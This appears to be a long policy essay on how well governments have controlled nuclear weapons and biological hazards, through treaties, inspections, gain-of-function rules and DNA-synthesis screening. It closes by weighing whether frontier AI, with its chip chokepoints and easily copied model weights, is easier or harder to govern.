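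Safeguards did catch North Korea, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992, inspectors found that its plutonium samples didn't match its declarations. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that a 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production but collapsed after October 2002, when Washington accused the country of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

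| Exposed | Weakness | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | Exporters had no common conditions | Supplier guidelines, 1978 | 4 years |
| Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors checked mainly what the state declared | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 6 years |
| Khan network, 2003 | Private traders worked outside supplier controls | Resolution 1540, 2004 | 6 months |
| North Korea, 2003 | A member can withdraw at three months' notice | None | Still open |

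Governments fixed three of these weaknesses, but only after someone had exploited them. The Khan network had been selling nuclear technology for more than a decade before the seizure. Fixes that came a few years late could still help, because most weapons programmes took many years. None of them reversed the original breach, since India and North Korea kept their weapons.

North Korea also shows that enforcement weakens when the major powers stop agreeing. The Security Council repeatedly tightened sanctions on the country until 2017, with Russia and China voting in favor. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

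### Iran's missing uranium

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67%, a level suitable for power reactors. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits, but the United States left in 2018, and Iran then went far beyond them. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons usually need. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated that this stock could be enough for up to ten bombs.

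On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to an agency report published by Tabnak (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November. A second war began in February 2026.

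Between September and November 2026, inspectors visited only Iran's undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026). The IAEA is supposed to verify highly enriched uranium every month, but it hadn't been able to verify Iran's stock for about a year and a half. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the agency also didn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced just before the 2025 strikes. The agency says it can't rule out that Iran diverted material, which is different from having evidence that it did.

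In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action there unlikely because Russia and China, which both have a veto, opposed the referral. A similar referral in 2006 led to several rounds of sanctions. Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States threatens to attack it again. The United States and its European allies reply that there is no technical obstacle to resuming them.

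The bombing clearly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. In October Grossi saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the bombing also ended monitoring of the material Iran would need for a bomb, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium are much easier to hide than an enrichment plant. Whether the bombing made the world safer depends partly on where that uranium is now.

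### Weaker limits on the arms race

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they could put pressure on most of those that tried. Neither could put much pressure on the other, so their own arsenals kept growing. Their first agreement to limit these arsenals, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, sixteen years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

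The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen from its Cold War peak to about 12,000. Treaties helped by setting schedules and letting Washington and Moscow inspect each other's cuts, but most of the reduction came as the Cold War ended and both wanted smaller arsenals. Some of the largest cuts, to short-range weapons, came from parallel promises they made in 1991 without a treaty.

**New START**, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Each side actually had about 1,700 deployed, partly because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead even if it could carry many. The limit didn't cover stored warheads, which bring each country's total to roughly 4,000, according to Fox News'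 *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although both Russia and the United States said they still respected the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, and it has long refused to negotiate limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their larger arsenals.

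On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The most hopeful sign was that Xi's own statement didn't repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first.

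The arms race could eventually weaken the limits on proliferation too. As *A subtle call to greatness* describes, non-nuclear members made the NPT permanent in 1995 without making this conditional on disarmament, so they gave up their best chance to bargain. *Is the NPT unraveling?* notes that slow progress on disarmament has led to speculation that the treaty may collapse. Resentment has led to many angry conferences, but only one country has withdrawn so far.

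### Close calls

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, partly because of luck. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

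Historians disagree about how close some of these incidents came to war. But 80 years without a nuclear war doesn't prove that the risk was small. If the chance of one had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. Even at 3% a year, it would be about 9%. The three incidents all involved American and Soviet weapons, so limiting the number of nuclear states to nine would not have prevented them.

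## How well have governments controlled biological hazards?

Biological materials are harder for inspectors to track than the kilograms of uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear bomb, because pathogens can be grown from a tiny sample and the same equipment is used for medicine and weapons work. Governments have therefore relied less on counting material and more on bans, funding conditions and checks on who may work with dangerous organisms. The effectiveness of these tools has varied greatly between state weapons programmes, risky research and private attackers.

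### A weapons ban without inspectors

The **Biological Weapons Convention** opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now nearly 190 states, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a state may keep dangerous agents for vaccines or other peaceful work if the types and quantities fit that use. This wording covers organisms that nobody had discovered in 1972, but it also means an inspector who found a dangerous culture would have to judge what it was for.

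The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that has joined and suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted a treaty without them partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value. President Nixon had already renounced the American programme unilaterally in 1969.

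Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded their programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that hid much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other governments no right to inspect the site. Western officials learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

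In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The first objection is serious, since a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine plant. But visits can make cheating riskier without catching everyone, and a right to visit Sverdlovsk would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to keep blaming the 1979 anthrax outbreak there on tainted meat. The talks collapsed in 2001, and members have not agreed on a replacement.

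The convention's support unit has four staff posts, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people. The unit arranges meetings and collects yearly declarations, which many members don't send. In 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, but by the end of 2025 it had not agreed on a way to verify compliance. The next review conference is due by 2027. Trump told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how the system would work. The US State Department believes that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both countries deny.

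### From Asilomar to the funding pause

Scientists wrote the first rules for genetic engineering. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the risks. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to each experiment's estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

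The pause held, probably because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and most wanted money from the same funder. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The guidelines still apply, but only as a condition of NIH support, and they cover recombinant and synthetic genetic material, not ordinary pathogens. NIH (2026) has proposed extending them to naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, a change its *Request for Comment* (2026) presents as an update to a framework nearly 50 years old. The comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH had not adopted the draft by late November.

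Later disputes concerned gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, and in particular experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or deadly. Supporters say these experiments can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines, while critics think an accident could start a pandemic. In 2011 two teams with US funding reported that they had adapted bird flu to spread between mammals. The US government responded with a review policy in 2012.

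In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and asked other researchers to stop such work voluntarily. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. NIH eventually exempted 10 of the 21 projects affected, which cut the pause to about half its original size. Some of these exemptions were probably sensible, because the pause had also covered studies aimed at finding treatments.

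In December 2017 a review framework replaced the pause. Funding agencies had to refer proposals for research that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen to a health department panel, which weighed the risks and benefits. The panel had reviewed only three projects when GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the system in January 2023. GAO found that the department had not explained when research was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen, so agencies could apply the test differently. The department also disclosed little about its reviews, so outsiders could not tell whether agencies had referred so few projects because scientists rarely proposed such work.

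The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024 that combined the separate rules for enhanced pathogens and for research that others could misuse. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it.

### The 2025 order and its deadlines

Funding stopped quickly. NIH withdrew its version of the 2024 policy within two days, and on 18 June it gave institutions until the end of the month to search their research portfolios for dangerous gain-of-function work (Elliott, 2025). NIH said it would terminate funding for such work by foreign institutions in countries of concern or without adequate oversight, and suspend funding for the rest, according to the University of Maine's *Research Compliance*.

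Writing the replacement rules took much longer. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), gave officials 90 days to revise the rules on screening DNA orders, 120 days to replace the research policy, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding (PolicyRisk, *Crackdown*). The first two deadlines had passed by September 2025, and the White House science office didn't respond when Reason (2025) asked about the delay. The new research policy came out more than ten months late and set further deadlines.

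| Task | Due | Progress by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise DNA-screening rules | 3 August 2025 | Over a year late; NIH guidance issued 13 November 2026 |
| Replace the research policy | 2 September 2025 | Issued 20 July 2026 |
| Strategy for research without federal funding | 1 November 2025 | Left to a working group in July 2026 |
| Create a single federal review body | 18 October 2026 | Unclear |
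| Give laboratories guidance on the new policy | 17 November 2026 | NIH guidance apparently still missing |
| Set up review groups at research institutions | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

The guidance deadline is ambiguous because one part of the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 120 days and another gives them 180, which would move the deadline to 16 January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period and says the suspension will end once the guidance and the review body are both in place. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the flagged research as paused, so at least one condition had probably not been met.

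As of late 2026, the new policy has formally replaced those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but its review system isn't working yet. The 2025 suspension of federally funded projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research is still in force after about 18 months. The 2014 pause lasted more than three years. An agency can suspend grants with a notice, but a review system needs experts, criteria and trained staff at every institution.

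The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible. Research that only has the potential to produce such an outcome can receive federal funding if the new federal body confirms that it falls outside the ban. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

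Older rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens and experiments, while the new test can apply to any biological agent. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of such experiments, welcomes the broader test in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* because no list can anticipate everything scientists will try. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories will hamper work on infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society would rather the government spend money on safer facilities and training.

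The new wording doesn't solve the problem GAO found. An outcome counts as potential if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and experts will disagree about what is trivial. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that the difference between "substantial risk" and mere potential decides whether a project is banned or can go to review. The scientist who wants the grant makes the first judgement, much as New York employers decide whether the city's hiring law covers their software.

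But there are more checks on that judgement than in New York. The scientist must sign a statement, the institution must certify the application, and the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that say a project carries no such risk. If a statement is false, the institution can lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Those penalties could make institutions cautious enough to abandon useful work as well as dangerous work.

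The policy's requirements have much less effect on a company that takes no federal money. The policy encourages such a company to adopt similar oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect its future eligibility for funding. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. Universities with federal funding must report their privately funded research of this kind, so officials can at least learn how much of it happens there.

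### Access to pathogens and synthetic DNA

Rules on who may hold dangerous pathogens apply to private laboratories too. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. Congress responded by strengthening the **select-agent rules**, which cover a list of particularly dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register before they hold a listed agent, and staff need a federal security check before they can access one. Violations can lead to criminal charges, whoever pays for the research.

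The FBI concluded in 2008 that the 2001 anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before he could stand trial. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had authorised access, and registering his laboratory wouldn't have stopped him. A security check might have, but only if it had detected his deteriorating mental health. Registration and security checks don't prevent ordinary mistakes either. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army facility had spent about a decade sending out live anthrax samples that it believed were dead.

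Companies that make DNA to order offer another point of control. Researchers email them a sequence and receive the DNA by post, so the companies can check both the order and the customer. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace American screening back to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus. Private developers produced screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene-synthesis companies used it voluntarily before the government issued guidance.

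The government's 2024 framework added a financial incentive. From April 2025, many federally funded researchers had to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that said they followed the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Within weeks, the 2025 order called for the framework to be replaced. In early September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department's page on the rules, still told readers to wait for the new version.

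A stricter standard was due on 13 October, requiring DNA suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those resembling known threats. Ram noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that eleven days before that date, the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The government has since issued a new national policy. According to Harvard Medical School's list, grantees have until 13 July 2027 to start buying their DNA from suppliers who meet it, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for benchtop machines. NIH's older requirements apply in the meantime.

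All of these duties depend on the buyer's funding. Someone who pays privately can order from a company that doesn't screen, and US law generally doesn't forbid the sale. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* therefore recommends that Congress extend screening to everyone. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders. It would also require audits and test orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

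Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member states must approve. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That is plausible, but the incentive is much weaker while the US rules cover only federally funded buyers.

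Many companies support mandatory rules, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. A company that screens pays for software and staff, and may lose customers to a cheaper competitor that doesn't. A law requiring all companies to screen would remove that disadvantage. Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture.

Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). These targets are ambitious for an industry that has screened voluntarily for about twenty years, and meeting them would still leave some suppliers outside the system.

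### Why have there been so few attacks?

Biological attacks by private groups have been rare, and very few have killed anyone. Governments can't claim all the credit, because such attacks are hard to carry out and few people want to try. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best test case because it had the intent, the money and trained scientists.

The Aum cult tried to make and spread biological weapons several times in the early 1990s but, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless vaccine strain. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

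Policy did little to stop Aum. Japan then had no system comparable to today's select-agent rules, and police were reluctant to investigate a registered religious organisation. The cult's biological programme failed mainly because the work was difficult and its members made mistakes. Limited access to pathogens may also have mattered. Aum was rich but still ended up with a harmless strain, and controls on pathogen collections make that kind of failure more likely. But Aum is only one case, and a more competent group might not repeat its errors.

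The small number of attacks is weak evidence about whether government controls work. Suppose ten capable groups try to get a usable pathogen over several decades. Without controls, each has a 50% chance of succeeding and, if it does, a 10% chance of carrying out a deadly attack. The chance of no deadly attack is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If controls halve each group's chance of getting a pathogen, the chance of no deadly attack rises to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a policy could halve the expected number of attacks even though the most likely outcome, with or without it, is no attacks.

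The record so far is good, probably mostly because the technical work is hard and few people want to cause such harm. Controls matter more against people who already have the skills, as the anthrax letters suggest. They will also matter more if the work becomes easy enough for more people to do.

### Smallpox

The greatest success in controlling a biological hazard was the eradication of smallpox, which killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In many places, health workers stopped the virus from spreading by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it, so they didn't have to vaccinate everyone.

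Smallpox could be eradicated because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise and its vaccine gave lasting protection. Politics also helped, because every country gained from eradication and none had to give up a military or commercial advantage. The Soviet Union proposed the global campaign in 1958 and donated huge amounts of vaccine, while the United States supplied money and experts. Results were easy to check because health workers could offer rewards for reported cases and then investigate them.

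In 1978 the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. WHO then pressed laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Within a few years the only declared stocks were at two sites, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia still keep these stocks, now in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia, where WHO teams inspect the laboratories' safety. Most countries had little reason to keep a virus that no longer threatened their people, so they lost almost nothing by giving it up.

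Governments have confined the smallpox virus less completely than they eradicated the disease. Soviet scientists secretly developed the virus as a weapon while their government was supporting the eradication campaign. In 2014, staff clearing a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found six forgotten vials of it, at least two of which still contained live virus. WHO's members have repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the last declared stocks, partly because some researchers want them for work on drugs and vaccines. Destroying them would also offer less protection than it once would have, because scientists can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA.

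## Is AI easier or harder to control than nuclear and biological hazards?

For a government trying to control it, AI resembles enriched uranium during training, when a frontier model needs huge numbers of chips in large buildings. Once trained, the model resembles a pathogen, because it is a file that anyone who has it can copy. AI differs from both in its private ownership and commercial value.

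The table compares nine features that could explain why governments controlled some hazards better than others. The last two columns are judgements.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biological hazards | Frontier AI | Effect on control of AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Few, since pathogens multiply | Advanced chips | Easier than biology | High for now |
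| Visible facilities | Mostly large plants | Weapons work can look like vaccine work | Large data centres, but their work is hidden | Easier than biology | Medium |
| Capable actors | Nine armed states, more that could build a bomb | Many laboratories | Perhaps ten companies at the frontier, many more behind | Easier at the frontier only | Medium |
| Cost of copying | High, since each bomb needs new material | Low | Almost nothing | Harder than nuclear | High |
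| Commercial value | Modest | Large, but rarely from the deadliest agents | Very large | Harder than both | High |
| Military value | Decisive from the first bomb | Doubtful | Large, and rises with performance | Harder than biology | Low |
| Owners | Governments at first | Governments, universities, companies | Mostly companies | Cuts both ways | Low |
| Agreement on danger | Strong | Strong on weapons, weak on research | Weak | Harder than nuclear | Medium |
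| Shared disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Epidemics, but no large modern attack | Security incidents | Harder than nuclear | Low |

Adding up the rows wouldn't settle the question, because one feature can cancel out another. For example, a scarce input gives a government little control over a model that is already on the internet.

### Chips as enriched uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes governing AI with a system modeled on nuclear governance. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier training, and countries that didn't comply couldn't import the most advanced chips. The system would control chips much as the nuclear one controls enriched uranium, because chips are hard to make, developers need them in bulk, and inspectors can count them.

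In some ways, AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each type of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so governments can restrict them without affecting phones or cars. These chips also go out of date within a few years, so smugglers have to keep obtaining new ones, whereas enriched uranium stolen in 1990 would still work in a bomb today.

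Large training sites are also hard to hide. Belfield expected the biggest to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030, as much electricity as a city of a million people. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) nevertheless rates AI as the worst case for arms control on all eight dimensions it considers, and calls AI "unobservable" because it is software. That description fits a finished model on a disk, but not the data centre that trained it. The paper also calls chemical and biological facilities observable, although the Soviet Union hid the purpose of Biopreparat for well over a decade.

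*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes a more convincing middle position. A cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that outsiders can find. But they can't tell what it is computing just by finding it, because it may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at once.

AI chips are a chokepoint, but governments have guarded it badly. Belfield was too optimistic about smuggling when he wrote in 2024 that most assessments found it small. Epoch later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025.

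### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that export cartels work only if members control something nobody else can get without them. Uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but chips meet it only until Chinese companies catch up. Export controls therefore give governments time, and governments have to decide how to use it. Belfield replies that chip supply chains took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Both could be right, since a temporary chokepoint can still be useful for ten years.

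A more serious problem for the nuclear comparison is that AI models are easy to copy. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the model, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the uranium. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and notes that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel. Pathogens are a closer comparison because a stolen sample can multiply. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in a day only because the model ran on servers under its control. If it had published the weights before the Commerce Department sent its letter, it could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

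A copied model still needs chips to run. One user may need only a few, but serving millions takes many thousands, so chip controls can limit how many people use a stolen model. They offer much less protection if a single user could do serious harm.

Civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to separate. A country can run nuclear power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, the two steps that lead to a weapon (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The Bulletin's claim that those steps have no peaceful purpose is too strong, since France separates plutonium for reactor fuel. But nuclear inspectors still have a few sensitive processes to watch, whereas the same AI model can find flaws in both a customer's software and an enemy's.

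Horowitz and Kahn also observe that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the military value of AI rises gradually with performance. This makes limits harder to define, because AI has no clear threshold to forbid, like a first bomb. It could also make limits easier to accept, since a rival would gain little from minor cheating. This would no longer hold if a small lead in AI could become permanent, which nobody can yet rule out.

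Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds, arguing that researchers can learn even from a nuclear policy that wouldn't work for AI, and can draw concepts for thinking about rivalry from nuclear history. This is a good reason to study the comparison, but not to expect an AI agency to repeat the IAEA's results.

### When training gets cheaper

Chip controls work best when a dangerous capability always takes a lot of compute. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute.

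A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by two-thirds every year, a rate chosen for illustration, an equally capable model would take about 3,600 chips after two years and about 700 after three and a half, over the same 90 days. Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre can rent slightly more than that, about 750 chips, to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence.

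Efficiency does less to close the gap between leaders and followers, because a company that still had 32,000 chips after three and a half years could use the same methods to do the equivalent of 47 of the original runs. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead much longer than they can keep any particular capability out of reach. That may be enough to keep China from overtaking the United States, but it would only delay the point at which a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

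Training runs are also becoming a less complete guide to what a model can do. Daley notes that developers can now get new abilities from an existing model by giving it more computing time to reason through each answer. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or a way to train across many scattered sites, would weaken his proposals.

Nuclear technology also became harder to control as it improved. Early uranium enrichment plants were enormous and used a lot of electricity, but centrifuges could do the work in smaller buildings with far less power. This helped A. Q. Khan's customers and made secret plants harder to find. Supplier controls became less effective but still had some effect, partly because centrifuges were difficult to build. A better AI training method can spread more easily, as a paper or a few pages of code.

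### Private owners and paying customers

At the start of the nuclear age, the US government owned the technology. From 1946 to 1964, the law barred companies from owning enriched uranium or plutonium, so officials could decide directly how much to produce and who could use it. By contrast, companies own the frontier AI models, employ most of the experts and finance the data centres.

Private ownership of AI leaves a government less well informed, but not always weaker. A government has more power over a company on its territory than over a rival state. The Soviet Union could refuse the Baruch Plan, whereas Anthropic had little choice but to obey Lutnick's letter. That power doesn't extend to companies abroad, and a government may hesitate to use it on firms it sees as national champions.

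Commercial value creates more consistent pressure against controls on AI than against controls on nuclear and biological hazards. Most countries lost almost nothing by giving up their smallpox stocks. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, according to Horowitz and Kahn, and a country can have it without nuclear weapons. By contrast, the big technology companies need paying customers to justify their enormous spending on AI. Any rule that delays a model also delays revenue, so regulators can expect well-funded opposition to every such rule.

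There is also less agreement that AI is dangerous than that nuclear and biological hazards are. Bommasani and colleagues report that experts disagree on how likely severe harms from AI are, and cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Belfield argues that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will produce better evidence. But in June 2026, officials, Anthropic and outside security experts disagreed about whether a single jailbreak justified withdrawing a model.

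### Does competition decide?

If competition forces countries to adopt powerful technologies, the features that make AI easier to control may matter little. The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a careful version of this argument in 2015 and called the mechanism **military–economic adaptationism**. Societies make different choices about technology, and some of those choices bring wealth or military power. Societies that reject them risk defeat, poverty or dependence, so they either copy their rivals or lose influence. Over time, the technologies that help societies compete spread, even if nobody likes the result.

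Japan's rulers cut off most foreign trade in the 1630s, and the country's weapons changed little for two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan couldn't resist their demands, and within a few decades it was industrialising as fast as it could. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries generally adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Their work mostly concerns countries adopting what others have already invented, so it supports the claim that AI will spread more strongly than the claim that nobody can slow its invention.

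Dafoe argues that technological determinism fits better on a large scale, across many societies and long periods, while a closer look reveals more room for decisions. Japan, for example, held out for more than 200 years. A government could therefore gain two more years to test AI models without contradicting his argument.

Competitive pressure also doesn't fully explain what countries did about nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan went without the most powerful weapon in history and became two of the world's richest countries. They didn't suffer for it because the United States protected them. Governments can therefore change the incentives that competition creates, although in this case it took an expensive alliance.

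### Technologies that people held back

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) counters the determinist view by listing technologies that people could have developed much faster, including human cloning, genetic changes to embryos, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and nuclear energy. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Even without a treaty, countries have mostly avoided genetically altering babies, and a scientist in China who did it was sentenced to prison.

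Grace offers these examples as guesses, without having investigated each one. Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint and says many need further analysis. Some technologies on such lists may simply have worked badly. Electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars a century ago, probably more because of poor batteries than because of any social choice.

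It is also unclear how tempting these technologies were. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reviews case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't paid for it. A country that paid for it and captured 1% of a $1 trillion benefit would gain $10 billion, which might barely cover the cost. A very large country would capture more, so some temptation remains. For Korzekwa, this uncertainty about who would benefit is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

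Human cloning is an even weaker test of whether governments can control AI. A few parents might badly want a cloned child, but the market would be small, and a government hoping for talented citizens would have to wait twenty years for the clones to grow up. An AI developer can start selling a model on the day of its release and use it to help build the next one.

The restraint also happened early, while few people depended on the technology. Scientists largely avoided research on geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers then rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI already supports a large industry and many careers, so disapproval among researchers would have less effect.

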